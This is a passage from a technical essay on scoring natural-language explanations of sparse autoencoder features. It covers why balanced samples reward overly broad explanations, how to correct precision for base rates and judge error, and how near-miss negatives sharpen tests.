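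### Surprisal and embedding scoring

*Surprisal scoring* asks the judge no questions. It measures how much an explanation helps a language model predict a context. For context *x* and explanation *z*, Paulo and colleagues calculate:

information value = log *p*(*x* | *z*) − log *p*(*x* | dummy)

The dummy is a fixed explanation, "Various unrelated sentences". The score is the AUC of these values, which compares firing contexts with non-firing ones.

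The formula is close to PMI, log *p*(*x* | *z*) − log *p*(*x*). The dummy explanation stands in for no explanation, and subtracting its term removes the advantage of text that is easy to predict anyway. Surprisal scoring might therefore reward specific explanations, as PMI does.

Given an explanation, an ideal language model would spread its probability over exactly the text that fits, in proportion to how common each text is. Every fitting context would then have an information value of −log₂ of the explanation's base rate, which is 3.32 bits for BROAD and 9.83 bits for RIGHT. The AUC only compares contexts under the same explanation, and raising the value of all fitting contexts equally can't change their order, so the explanation gets no credit for being specific. With this ideal model, the AUC equals the balanced accuracy from detection. Real models give graded probabilities, so the match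 is not exact, but the final AUC step still doesn't reward a description for being rare.

*Embedding scoring* uses a small model that turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The explanation acts as a search query, and each context's rating is its cosine similarity to the query. The score is again the AUC. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and found that one with 7 billion did not do much better.

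They estimated the cost of scoring one feature on 100 contexts, and the price for 100,000 features with two different judges:

| | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

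Embedding scoring needs about 4,000 input tokens per feature, which costs roughly $50 for 100,000 features. Prices change quickly, but the cost ratios between the methods depend mainly on token counts.

The methods that need the least compute also agree least with people. Paulo and colleagues had human raters judge 81 explanations on a total of 700 contexts. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. These correlations are weak evidence of how well a method detects explanations that are too broad, because the raters judged how well an explanation suited one context at a time and had little chance to notice that it would also suit a lot of other text.

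### What a balanced sample does to the saffron explanations

Detection replaces the feature's base rate with one half. The saffron feature normally fires in one context in 1,000, but in the test it fires in half of the contexts. The table shows how this affects three explanations, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes and the sample matches the expected proportions. "Saffron or turmeric" is the slightly broad rival explanation that fits 2,300 contexts.

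| | BROAD | RIGHT | Saffron or turmeric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firing contexts accepted | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Share of non-firing contexts accepted | 0.0991 | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9505 | 0.9499 | 0.9993 |
| Precision, all text | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Precision, balanced sample | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1, all text | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| F1, balanced sample | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.999 |
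| Correlation, all text | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Correlation, balanced sample | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.999 |

BROAD narrowly beats RIGHT on balanced accuracy, and its precision appears to be 0.91 when it is actually 0.01. Switching to F1 or correlation doesn't help, because both clearly favour RIGHT on the full text but also rank it last on the balanced sample. In a real test with 200 contexts, the gap between BROAD and RIGHT is far smaller than the sampling error, so the winner would be nearly random, even though RIGHT is correct 82% of the time and BROAD 1%.

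The result for balanced accuracy follows from a short derivation. Let *p* be the feature's base rate, *q* the explanation's, and *J* the share of all contexts in which the feature fires and the text fits. The judge accepts a share *r* of the firing contexts and a share *f* of the non-firing ones:

*r* = *J* / *p*

*f* = (*q* − *J*) / (1 − *p*)

Balanced accuracy is (*r* + 1 − *f*) / 2, so subtracting one half leaves (*r* − *f*) / 2. Putting in the two expressions above and simplifying gives:

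balanced accuracy − ½ = (*J* − *pq*) / (2*p*(1 − *p*))

The numerator is leverage, and the denominator depends only on the feature. So for any one feature, balanced accuracy and leverage rank explanations in the same order, with BROAD just ahead of RIGHT.

The saffron feature has 1,000 firing contexts and 999,000 non-firing ones, and each group contributes half the score. Covering one more firing context therefore offsets wrongly including 999 non-firing ones. BROAD covers 100 more firing contexts than RIGHT, which is enough to offset 99,900 wrong inclusions. It has only 98,800 more wrong inclusions than RIGHT, so it scores higher.

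The bias grows as the text becomes more varied. If we add 9,000,000 contexts unrelated to food to the test text, BROAD's balanced accuracy rises to 0.995 while RIGHT's stays at 0.950. This widens BROAD's lead in balanced accuracy, whereas lift rises by the same factor for every explanation of the feature.

Using fewer contexts makes BROAD and RIGHT even harder to tell apart. *Beyond Token Scale* gives the judge four firing and four non-firing contexts per feature. It scores each explanation by the harmonic mean of the share of firing contexts accepted and the share of non-firing contexts rejected, which penalizes a low share more than the ordinary average does. BROAD's shares are 1.00 and 0.90 and RIGHT's are 0.90 and 1.00, so their harmonic means are equal. On eight contexts, each explanation has about a 66% chance of a perfect score.

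### Why researchers sample this way

Uniform sampling is worse for rare features. A uniform sample of 200 contexts has an 82% chance of containing none in which the saffron feature fires, which would make it impossible to estimate recall. Finding 100 contexts in which the feature fires would take a uniform sample of about 100,000. At the prices above, running detection with Llama 70B on samples of that size would cost about $588,000 for 100,000 features this rare, compared with about $1,200 for balanced samples of 200.

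Oversampling also makes scores less noisy for the same money. Paulo and colleagues accept the usual top-and-random sampling for this reason, while noting that it introduces bias. Atkinson and Feucht add a reason specific to neurons. A neuron with several meanings may have no simple explanation that covers all its firing, so testing mainly on the excerpts that activate it most strongly shows whether the method would work if each neuron had only one meaning. This is a sensible way to test a method, but it gives little reason to trust any particular explanation.

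Paulo and colleagues also argue that simulation prioritises the wrong thing. An SAE feature doesn't fire on nearly all text, so they think an explanation should above all help a judge distinguish text where the feature fires from text where it doesn't. This is a good argument for including many non-firing contexts, and detection does penalise extremely vague explanations. "Text written in words" matches every context and scores exactly 0.5. For the feature about food and leftovers, the explanation about tokens near prepositions and articles scored 0.54, while the clear one scored 0.89.

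Sampling across the whole range of firing strengths is also an improvement. The explanation that described the "buffer" feature only as something that separates or protects scored 0.74 on detection, and the one that also covered "buffs" and "Buffy" scored 0.93. Testing only the strongest contexts would probably not have revealed this difference.

The weakness is that the non-firing contexts are too easy. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random contexts can't show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a particular setting, because the word rarely appears in them. EleutherAI had already called random counterexamples "a weak signal for precision" and suggested taking harder ones from similar features.

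EleutherAI also tried *generation scoring*, in which a language model writes ten new texts from the explanation and the score is the number of texts that activate the feature. This measures precision without searching for rare text. Across 300 explanations, a significant fraction produced no text that activated the feature, although some of these failures may be due to the model that wrote the texts.

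### Converting the result to natural rates

A balanced sample still contains most of what is needed to work out the real precision. Drawing the firing and non-firing contexts separately doesn't distort *r* or *f*, since each is a share within one group. Only the mixture of the two groups is artificial, and the feature's base rate *p* puts it right:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

For BROAD, *r* is 1 and *f* is 0.0991, so precision is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.099), or 0.01. The base rate costs almost nothing to measure, because running the SAE on a large body of text requires no judge. If a paper reports only the precision *m* on a sample with equal numbers of firing and non-firing contexts, the same correction reads:

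precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *m*) / *m*) × ((1 − *p*) / *p*))

BROAD's 0.91 turns back into 0.01. F1 then follows from the corrected precision and *r*, which is simply recall.

The conversion is impossible if a paper reports only balanced accuracy, because many combinations of *r* and *f* give the same score. In one of Paulo and colleagues' experiments, the median detection score was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for explanations assigned at random. At a base rate of 0.001, a score of 0.74 is compatible with any precision from 0.002 (if the judge accepts all the firing contexts and 52% of the others) to 1 (if it accepts 48% of the firing contexts and none of the others). Reporting *r* and *f* separately would add one column to a table.

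Even with both shares, a small sample gives a very rough estimate of precision for a specific explanation. RIGHT has a true precision of 0.82 and wrongly fits only two in 10,000 non-firing contexts. A sample of 100 non-firing contexts will usually contain none of these, so the estimated precision will be 1.00. If the sample contains one, the estimate drops to 0.08.

### Top-and-random sampling and high scores

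Top-and-random sampling is harder to correct. Its firing contexts come from the top of the feature's range, so they give a biased estimate of recall, and its random contexts are too few to contain many mistakes.

Huang and colleagues show how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the explanation predicts them correctly. The error lowers the score only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share *n* of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance of this is 1 − (1 − *n*)⁵, or roughly 5*n* when *n* is small. If *n* is one in 1,000, the test would miss the error 99.5% of the time.

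BROAD matches enough text that five random contexts would include at least one about food 41% of the time. Simulation also penalizes BROAD because the judge has to predict which tokens make the feature fire. Given only "text about food", it would predict high values for "rice" and "onion" as well as "saffron", which lowers the correlation even on the strongest excerpts. Simulation penalizes explanations much less when they name the right token but omit the condition under which it makes the feature fire.

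The feature for "don't stop" is an example. The explanation that covered every "stop" picked the right token in the top excerpts, and random excerpts seldom contain the word. According to the contributors' notes to OpenAI's 2023 study, Leo Gao discovered the neuron and was the first to notice that explanations were too broad, so the problem was known from the start.

Gao and colleagues later wrote that the simulation score "disproportionately depends on recall". They considered precision too expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the simulator, so they used explanations that a program can check instead. Their method, an improved version of one called Neuron to Graph, takes text that activates a feature and finds the shortest string of tokens that still activates it. It then replaces each token that makes no difference with a wildcard. Searching a large body of text for a pattern takes little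 compute, so low precision is easy to find. One feature's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another's had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. However, token patterns can't express an idea such as "text about food".

Oikarinen and colleagues provide the most controlled evidence, because they kept the correlation formula and changed only the sample. They took 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of each neuron's values and 25 at random. They then ran their two sanity tests, which check whether a score falls when a correct explanation becomes too narrow or too broad.

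| | Correlation, uniform sample | Correlation, top-and-random |
|---|---|---|
| Score fell when labels were missing | 99% | 88% |
| Score fell when there were extra labels | 100% | 60% |
| Picking out correct explanations (AUPRC) | 0.88 | 0.66 |

Correlation was the best rule for picking out correct explanations under uniform sampling, but with top-and-random sampling it fell slightly below recall, which scored 0.67. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the drop to any measure behaving more like recall when the sample is mostly the strongest inputs. Some of the drop may also come from the smaller sample, since the top-and-random test used only 50 inputs and the uniform test used far more. But sample size wouldn't explain why results worsened so much more on the extra-labels test than on the missing-labels test.

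The audit by Huang and colleagues suggests that the bias matters in practice. The high-scoring explanations they tested had an average F1 of only 0.56, and the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1. Among these explanations, a score of 0.95 was no better a sign of accuracy than one of 0.82. But the scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, which left little room for a strong correlation, so simulation may still help separate good explanations from hopeless ones.

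### The scores in use in 2026

Simulation, detection and fuzzing are still in use, as are their original sampling methods. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes OpenAI's procedure as the dominant framework for automated interpretability, and *NeuronScope* (2026) uses a simulation score to judge explanations of neurons with several meanings. SAEBench, a widely used set of benchmarks for SAEs, uses detection. Chen examined fuzzing scores on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, where the judges' balanced accuracy averaged 0.838 over 1,001 runs. Chen also found that how test items are constructed can reveal the answers, which is a separate problem from breadth.

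*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports the AUC of explanations against random inactive contexts, with two language models alternating as explainer and judge. Alternating them guards against the quirks of a single judge, but AUC has the same weakness as balanced accuracy for rare features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the method of Paulo and colleagues and finds that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values score about as well as fully trained ones.

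Surprisal and embedding scoring seem less common. Neither appears in the pipelines that Chen examined or among the four metrics that *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested for reliability.

Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, where 1 is perfect. When they only reworded the explanations, reliability was between 0.82 and 0.93 for detection and between 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation, depending on the model. For fuzzing it was 0.24 and 0.27, so its scores depended heavily on phrasing. When they changed the random draw of firing examples, reliability fell to 0.18 or less for detection and to about zero for simulation. A small difference between two explanations'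 scores on a single sample is therefore weak evidence that one is better, even before any correction for breadth.

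## Estimating rare base rates from a limited number of labels

Counting how often a feature fires over a whole body of text takes little compute, but each explanation needs its own label for every context. At the detection prices above, a million labels from Llama 70B would cost about $59, which is affordable for one explanation but not for 100,000. The alternative is to label a small sample and estimate the rest.

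### What a few hundred labels can show

Suppose a judge reads 100 random non-firing contexts and none fits the explanation. The false positive rate *f*, the share of non-firing contexts that fit, could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of finding no fits in 100 contexts is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 3% is roughly the 95% upper confidence limit for *f*. For other sample sizes with no fits, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of contexts.

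For a feature that fires once in 1,000 contexts, a false positive rate of 3% gives a precision of about 0.03, even if the explanation matches every context where the feature fires. The clean sample is therefore compatible with any precision from 0.03 to 1.

Showing that precision is at least 0.5 takes about 3 / (*rp*) non-firing contexts, none of which fit the explanation, where *r* is recall and *p* is the feature's base rate. That is about 3,300 contexts for RIGHT, and about 330,000 for a feature that fires once in 100,000 contexts, at the same recall. RIGHT would still fail this test nearly half the time, because 0.02% of non-firing contexts really do mention saffron.

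Estimating recall takes far fewer labels. A sample of 100 firing contexts is enough to estimate RIGHT's recall as 0.90, plus or minus 0.06. Small samples can also show that an explanation is very broad, since about ten of the 100 non-firing contexts would fit BROAD.

### Which contexts to label

**Uniform sampling** gives every context the same chance of being selected, so the estimate needs no correction. It works well when many contexts match the explanation. A uniform sample of 1,000 contexts would estimate BROAD's base rate to be between about 8% and 12%.

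**Stratified sampling** divides the text into groups, usually by how strongly the feature fires, and samples each group separately. The researcher multiplies the share of each group's sample that fits the explanation by the group's size. If the sample has 100 of the 1,000 firing contexts and 100 of the 999,000 non-firing ones, each firing label stands for 10 contexts and each non-firing label for 9,990. In their comparison of scoring rules, Oikarinen and colleagues note that oversampling the strongest activations, as top-and-random sampling does, can still pass the extra-labels test with a similar correction.

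Reweighting removes the bias but not the noise, because one non-firing label can change the estimate by 9,990 contexts. Equal groups also use labels inefficiently, since the most accurate estimate of RIGHT's lift from a fixed number of labels requires about 99.5% of them to go to non-firing contexts.

**Importance sampling** selects each context *x* with its own probability *q*(*x*) and weights its label by *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the context's probability under uniform sampling. It is the best choice when a model that takes little compute can predict which contexts fit the explanation. The feature's activations can't guide sampling among non-firing contexts, because an SAE feature is zero on all of them.

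Suppose a small embedding model ranks the non-firing contexts by similarity to "mentions of saffron", and its top 5,000 include 190 of the 200 that fit. The judge labels 500 contexts from the top group and 500 from the remaining 994,000. About 19 of the first 500 fit, which gives an estimate of 190 for the top group. Almost certainly none of the second 500 fit. The estimated precision is 0.83, close to the true 0.82. A uniform sample of 1,000 non-firing contexts would most likely contain none that fit.

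This estimate depends on trusting the embedding model. None of the 500 labeled contexts from the lower group fit, but the rate there could still be 0.6%, which would mean about 6,000 more fitting contexts and reduce precision to 0.13. If one of the 500 had fit, the estimate would have risen by 1,988 and precision would have fallen to 0.29.

### Crowdsourced labels for image neurons

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, applied importance sampling to neurons in image networks, with paid workers as judges. They estimated correlation because it penalises both kinds of error. Labelling all 50,000 images for one explanation would have cost about $600 with three workers per image.

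Let *A*(*x*) be the neuron's value on image *x* and *C*(*x*) the label, each minus its average and divided by its standard deviation. Correlation is the average of *A*(*x*) × *C*(*x*), and the sampling rule that estimates this average with the least noise is:

*q*(*x*) ∝ |*A*(*x*) × *C*(*x*)|

The labels are unknown before the study, so the researchers predicted them with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. They then used the *p*/*q* weights to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the labels, and finally the correlation.

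They also replaced the majority vote over workers' answers with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that the concept is present from the answers, the workers' error rate and a prior probability. With an error rate of 23% and a prior of 5%, three yes answers out of three give a probability of 0.66, and two out of three give only 0.15. A majority vote would count both as a yes. If the prior were RIGHT's base rate, three yes answers would give 0.04.

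The published version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), reports smaller savings than the first.

| | First version, 2025 | Published version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in inputs, compared with uniform sampling | about 30 times | about 13 times |
| Further reduction in ratings from Bayesian pooling | about 5 times | about 3 times |
| Workers' error rate | 13% | 23% |
| Labels per explanation | 90 images, 2 workers each | 180 images, 3 workers each |
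| Expected error in the correlation | 12% to 16% | 20% to 25% |
| Cost of 1,000 explanations | $720, down from $108,000 | $2,160, down from about $90,000 |

The later figures are preferable because they come from a larger trial, with ten neurons instead of five and 600 images per neuron instead of 300. An expected error of 20% or more is acceptable for comparing averages over 100 neurons, but too large to tell apart two similar explanations of one neuron.

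The savings depend on how well the guide, SigLIP, recognises the concept. For about half of the neurons, SigLIP recognised it almost perfectly, and with 180 images the guided method reduced the average error from 68% to 9%. Where SigLIP did little better than chance, the error was still 27%. Sampling by the neuron's value alone did worse than guided sampling but much better than uniform sampling.

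The formula would work less well for SAE features. For the saffron feature, even a perfect guide would put 99.8% of the sampling probability on contexts where the feature fires and the text fits. The 200 non-firing mentions of saffron, which determine precision, would get 0.02%. The published version draws a fifth of its sample uniformly, but that is only 36 of 180 labels. For features this rare, it seems better to sample firing and non-firing contexts separately and use the guide only for the non-firing ones.

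### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose the judge accepts every context that fits and wrongly accepts 1% of those that don't. The table shows the results if this judge reads all one million contexts.

| | BROAD | RIGHT | NARROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts that fit | 100,000 | 1,100 | 10 |
| Contexts accepted | 109,000 | 11,089 | 10,010 |
| True precision | 0.01 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Measured precision | 0.009 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
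| True lift | 10 | 818 | 1,000 |
| Measured lift | 9 | 81 | 2 |

RIGHT's precision falls by a factor of ten because the judge's 9,989 mistakes far outnumber the 1,100 contexts that really fit. BROAD is hardly affected. The error happens to put NARROW last, but it would do the same to any correct explanation of a very rare feature. A balanced sample would not reveal the problem, since RIGHT's balanced accuracy falls only from 0.950 to 0.945.

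Wrong rejections affect the scores much less. If a judge wrongly rejected 1% of the fitting contexts at random, RIGHT's recall would fall from 0.90 to 0.89 and its precision would stay the same.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. People label a calibration set, which the judge then labels too. This gives *s*, the share of fitting contexts that the judge accepts, and *e*, the share of non-fitting contexts that it accepts. If the judge accepts a share *o* of the test contexts, the corrected rate is:

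*t* = (*o* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

For RIGHT, *o* is 0.011089, *s* is 1 and *e* is 0.01, which gives the true base rate of 0.0011. The same formula can correct the rates for firing and non-firing contexts separately, and precision follows from the corrected rates.

The calibration set is itself a sample, so the interval has to include its error. With *n* test contexts, and *m*₀ non-fitting and *m*₁ fitting contexts in the calibration set, the variance of *t* is approximately:

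(*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *e*(1 − *e*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁) / (*s* − *e*)²

Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten labels of each kind to decide how to divide the remaining calibration labels. When *t* is small, nearly all of them should go to non-fitting contexts.

The correction is useless for RIGHT with a calibration set of normal size. If *e* is estimated from 1,000 non-fitting contexts, its standard error is 0.003, nearly three times RIGHT's base rate, and the corrected rate would be negative about 30% of the time. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the base rate would take about 200,000 hand-labelled contexts, whereas hand-labelling a uniform sample of about 23,000 would give the same accuracy without the judge. But for BROAD, the correction needs only about an eleventh as many hand labels as direct labelling. As a rough guide, the correction saves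 labelling only if the judge's false acceptance rate is below the base rate being estimated.

Negative rates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it had only three labels to estimate one of the error rates, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

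In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) proposes checking Youden's J, which is *s* − *e*, before trusting a corrected result. The correction formula divides by J, so a low J makes the result unstable. But a high J is not enough when the thing being counted is rare, as in the saffron example, where the judge has a J of 0.99.

Fiedler also warns against calibrating a judge in one setting and reusing the result in another. On a set of biology questions, J differed by about 0.3 between the answers of two models, and using one calibration for both led to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was better. J probably varies at least as much between explanations, since "mentions of saffron" is much easier to judge than "formal writing". The mix of text also affects *e*. For the saffron explanation, *e* would be higher on a recipe site, because a judge is more likely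 to accept a passage about turmeric by mistake than one about ice fishing.

For a rare explanation, rechecking the contexts the judge accepted usually works better. The judge in the example accepts 10,188 non-firing contexts. If people recheck a random 1,000 of them, about 20 will fit, so roughly 200 of the 10,188 fit, give or take 88. If RIGHT's recall is already known, its precision is then between 0.76 and 0.89. This assumes that the judge rarely rejects a context that fits, which people can check on a few hundred known mentions of saffron.

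### An interval for lift

Lift can't be negative and can vary by factors of hundreds, so its interval is best calculated on the log scale. Suppose the judge makes no mistakes and finds that *k*₁ firing contexts and *k*₀ non-firing contexts fit, in two separate samples. If the feature's base rate is known, the standard error of the natural logarithm of lift is approximately:

SE = (1 − precision) × √((1 − *r*)/*k*₁ + (1 − *f*)/*k*₀)

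Suppose 90 of 100 firing contexts and 2 of 10,000 non-firing contexts fit RIGHT. Then *r* is 0.90, *f* is 0.0002, precision is 0.82 and lift is 818. The standard error is 0.18 × √(0.001 + 0.5), or 0.13. Dividing and multiplying 818 by e^(1.96 × 0.13) gives a 95% interval of about 636 to 1,053.

The upper end is impossible, because this feature's lift can't exceed 1,000. To avoid this, we can calculate the interval for log(*r*/*f*), whose standard error is just the square root, and then convert both ends to precision. This gives a precision of 0.53 to 0.95 and a lift of 529 to 947. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the two non-firing contexts, so labelling more firing ones would hardly help. Even this interval is rough, because there are so few fits.

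Both versions treat contexts as independent, which they aren't if many come from the same document. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a language model to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, accounts for both this dependence and judge error. It draws 82 papers at random with replacement, draws new values for the judge's two error rates, applies the correction and repeats this 10,000 times. The spread of the results gives the interval. The same method would work for explanations, with documents in place of papers.

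### A base rate belongs to a body of text

Even a perfect count applies only to the text that was counted, and the choice of text affects a large share of SAE features. In the SAE with 131,000 features per layer, Paulo and colleagues found that 30% of features fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a web collection, compared with 15% on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data. Lengthening the passages the model reads at once from 256 to 1,024 tokens also cut the share of features that never fired on RedPajama-v2 from 15% to 5%.

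Precision can also change between languages. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested published labels on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. A Serbian sentence can be written in Latin or Cyrillic letters with no change in wording. Karne chose features whose labels described content and that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. The table shows how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence, at two depths in Gemma 3 27B.

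| | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier except when it was written in Serbian Cyrillic. The label fits that context but the feature does not fire, so a precision measured on English text would be too high for Serbian. The size of the gap is less certain, because Karne selected the features by their firing in English and Russian, which favours those languages, and recorded firing only on the last token of each sentence. A feature that fired earlier would count as a miss.

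A reader needs the following details to check a score or convert it for use on other text. The second column gives an example for RIGHT.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Body of text | 1,000,000 contexts of English web text, none of them used to write the explanation |
| Unit | contexts of 32 tokens, from passages of 256 tokens |
| Threshold | any value above zero on any token |
| Sampling weights | 100 firing contexts, each standing for 10, and 10,000 non-firing contexts, each standing for about 100 |
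| Judge error | people confirmed all 92 accepted contexts, and the judge accepted 100 out of 100 known mentions of saffron |
| Estimate and interval | recall 0.90, precision 0.82 (0.53 to 0.95), lift 818 (529 to 947) |

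## Testing an explanation against near misses and similar features

In detection, about nine in ten randomly drawn non-firing contexts have nothing to do with food. A judge can reject those as easily with BROAD ("text about food") as with RIGHT ("mentions of saffron"), which is why the two explanations tied. A harder test uses *near-miss negatives*, which resemble the firing contexts but do not make the feature fire.

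### The local base rate

If every mention of saffron is in one of the example's 100,000 food contexts, dropping the other 900,000 contexts keeps all 1,000 firing contexts, so the feature now fires in 1% of the text instead of 0.1%. BROAD fits all the remaining text, so its lift is 1 and its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as guessing. RIGHT fits 1.1% of the food contexts and has a lift of 82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.95. The tie disappears because both measures now depend on each explanation's *local base rate*, the share of closely related text that it fits.

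Precision, recall and F1 don't change, since the contexts we dropped were all in cell *d*. Anyone who can fill in all four cells for the full text therefore doesn't need near misses, but they help when the judge can read only a small sample. BROAD fits about 10 of every 100 random non-firing contexts, but it fits every non-firing context about food. Near misses also reduce the number of labels needed. For an explanation with RIGHT's recall, ruling out a precision below 0.5 takes about 330 food contexts with no false match, compared with 3,300 contexts from the full text.

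The earlier formula still converts the result to ordinary precision if the feature's local rate of 0.01 replaces 0.001. But this works only if all the text that fits the explanation lies within the sampled neighbourhood. Some mentions of saffron would be about the colour of a monk's robe, and a test confined to food would miss them. Scoring explanations on random negatives as well as near misses guards against this.

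It is less clear how near the near misses should be. The table shows balanced accuracy for the same 1,000 firing contexts paired with each of four pools of non-firing contexts. The spice pool is an added assumption. It has 4,000 non-firing contexts, including all those that mention saffron or turmeric.

| Pool of non-firing contexts | BROAD | RIGHT | Saffron or turmeric | NARROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
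| All text (999,000) | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.999 | 0.505 |
| Food (99,000) | 0.500 | 0.949 | 0.993 | 0.505 |
| Spices (4,000) | 0.500 | 0.925 | 0.838 | 0.505 |
| Mentions of saffron (200) | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.505 |

Food contexts are close enough to show that BROAD is too broad, but "saffron or turmeric" still scores higher than RIGHT on them. RIGHT scores higher only when the pool has fewer than 11,000 contexts. In the last row, every near miss mentions saffron, so RIGHT fits them all and scores worse than guessing, although it wrongly fits only 200 contexts in a million. NARROW ("saffron in a paella recipe") ranks first in that row, though it clearly shouldn't.

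To test explanations fairly, researchers have to choose the negatives (texts that don't activate the feature) without looking at the explanations, and use the same negatives for every explanation of a feature. If they pick negatives because one explanation fits them, that explanation will fail, however rare such text is, so the hardest near misses are not the best ones to use. Even when each study's test is fair, near-miss scores can't be compared between studies that chose their negatives differently.

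Local lift doesn't remove rare-item bias either. On the food contexts NARROW has a lift of 100, still ahead of RIGHT's 82.

### Finding near misses in existing text

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for sentences that resemble the firing examples but don't activate the feature. They report that these close negatives are better at proving explanations wrong, and that scoring with them exposes biases in existing methods. They also split each explanation into components and refine it step by step in a tree search, which improved the explanations.

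The kind of similarity used in such a search determines which errors it can find. Searching by topic would find food contexts for the saffron feature. For the feature that fires on "stop" only after words such as "don't", it might return sentences about refusing or quitting that never use the word "stop", which would not reveal that the explanation omits this condition. Searching for sentences that contain "stop" would work better for that feature.

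Near misses for a feature can also come from contexts that activate other features in the SAE with similar decoder directions, since such features often respond to related text. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 and called it *neighbour scoring*. For each feature, it found the ten others with the most similar directions and took the ten contexts that activated each of them most strongly. Using these contexts as the non-firing items in detection cut balanced accuracy from over 80% to roughly chance. Accuracy recovered with more distant neighbours.

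EleutherAI acknowledged a flaw in this result. Similar features often fire on the same text, and nobody removed the contexts in which the original feature also fired, so some of the negatives were mislabelled. But this is unlikely to account for the whole drop. Balanced accuracy is 0.5 when the judge accepts the same share of negatives as of firing contexts. If the judge had been rejecting most of the genuine negatives, nearly all of the negatives would have had to be mislabelled to produce that result. The explanations were probably too vague to separate neighbouring features, but the experiment can't measure how vague they were.

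A test can avoid the problem by using only contexts in which the similar feature fires and the original one doesn't. The SAE supplies both values, so this check takes little compute and there is no good reason to skip it. If 10% of the food near misses were really firing contexts, RIGHT's balanced accuracy would fall only from 0.95 to 0.90, but its estimated precision would fall from 0.82 to 0.09. A correct explanation would score badly because the judge had correctly accepted the mislabelled contexts.

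### Near misses written by a language model

Existing text may not contain the case needed to test an explanation. In the earlier example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", no search can find "Tom" without "Hello" if the two always occur together in the text, but a language model can write such a sentence. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* suggests both harder negatives and synthetic text as remedies for overly broad explanations.

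*SAGE* (2025) uses this kind of test to write explanations. A language model proposes several explanations for a feature, writes text to test each one, checks whether the feature fires, and revises the explanations accordingly. Suppose a feature seems to respond to all contractions ending in "n't". If it fires on test sentences with "can't" but not on those with "won't" and "don't", the model has to narrow the explanation to "can't".

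The same method can also test whether a feature responds to something simpler than its label. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to help find counterexamples. They also use *token injection*, which means inserting suspected trigger words into other text. If inserting "therefore" into a recipe activates a supposed reasoning feature, the feature is responding to the word.

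Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, turn such tests into a score. Their agent, DAFI, explains both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the model's output. For the first part, a language model reads the explanation and writes a set *P* of texts that should activate the feature and a set *B* of *boundary* texts, which are close in meaning but fall outside the explanation. With *f*(*x*) for the feature's highest value on text *x* and τ for the firing threshold:

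activation coverage = share of *P* with *f*(*x*) > τ

boundary rejection = share of *B* with *f*(*x*) ≤ τ

Input score = 2 × coverage × rejection / (coverage + rejection)

DAFI's boundary texts lie just outside the *explanation*, so if the feature fires on one, the explanation is too narrow, whereas near misses in detection resemble the text on which the feature fires, so if a judge accepts one, the explanation is too broad. DAFI detects excessive breadth through activation coverage, which estimates precision on generated text.

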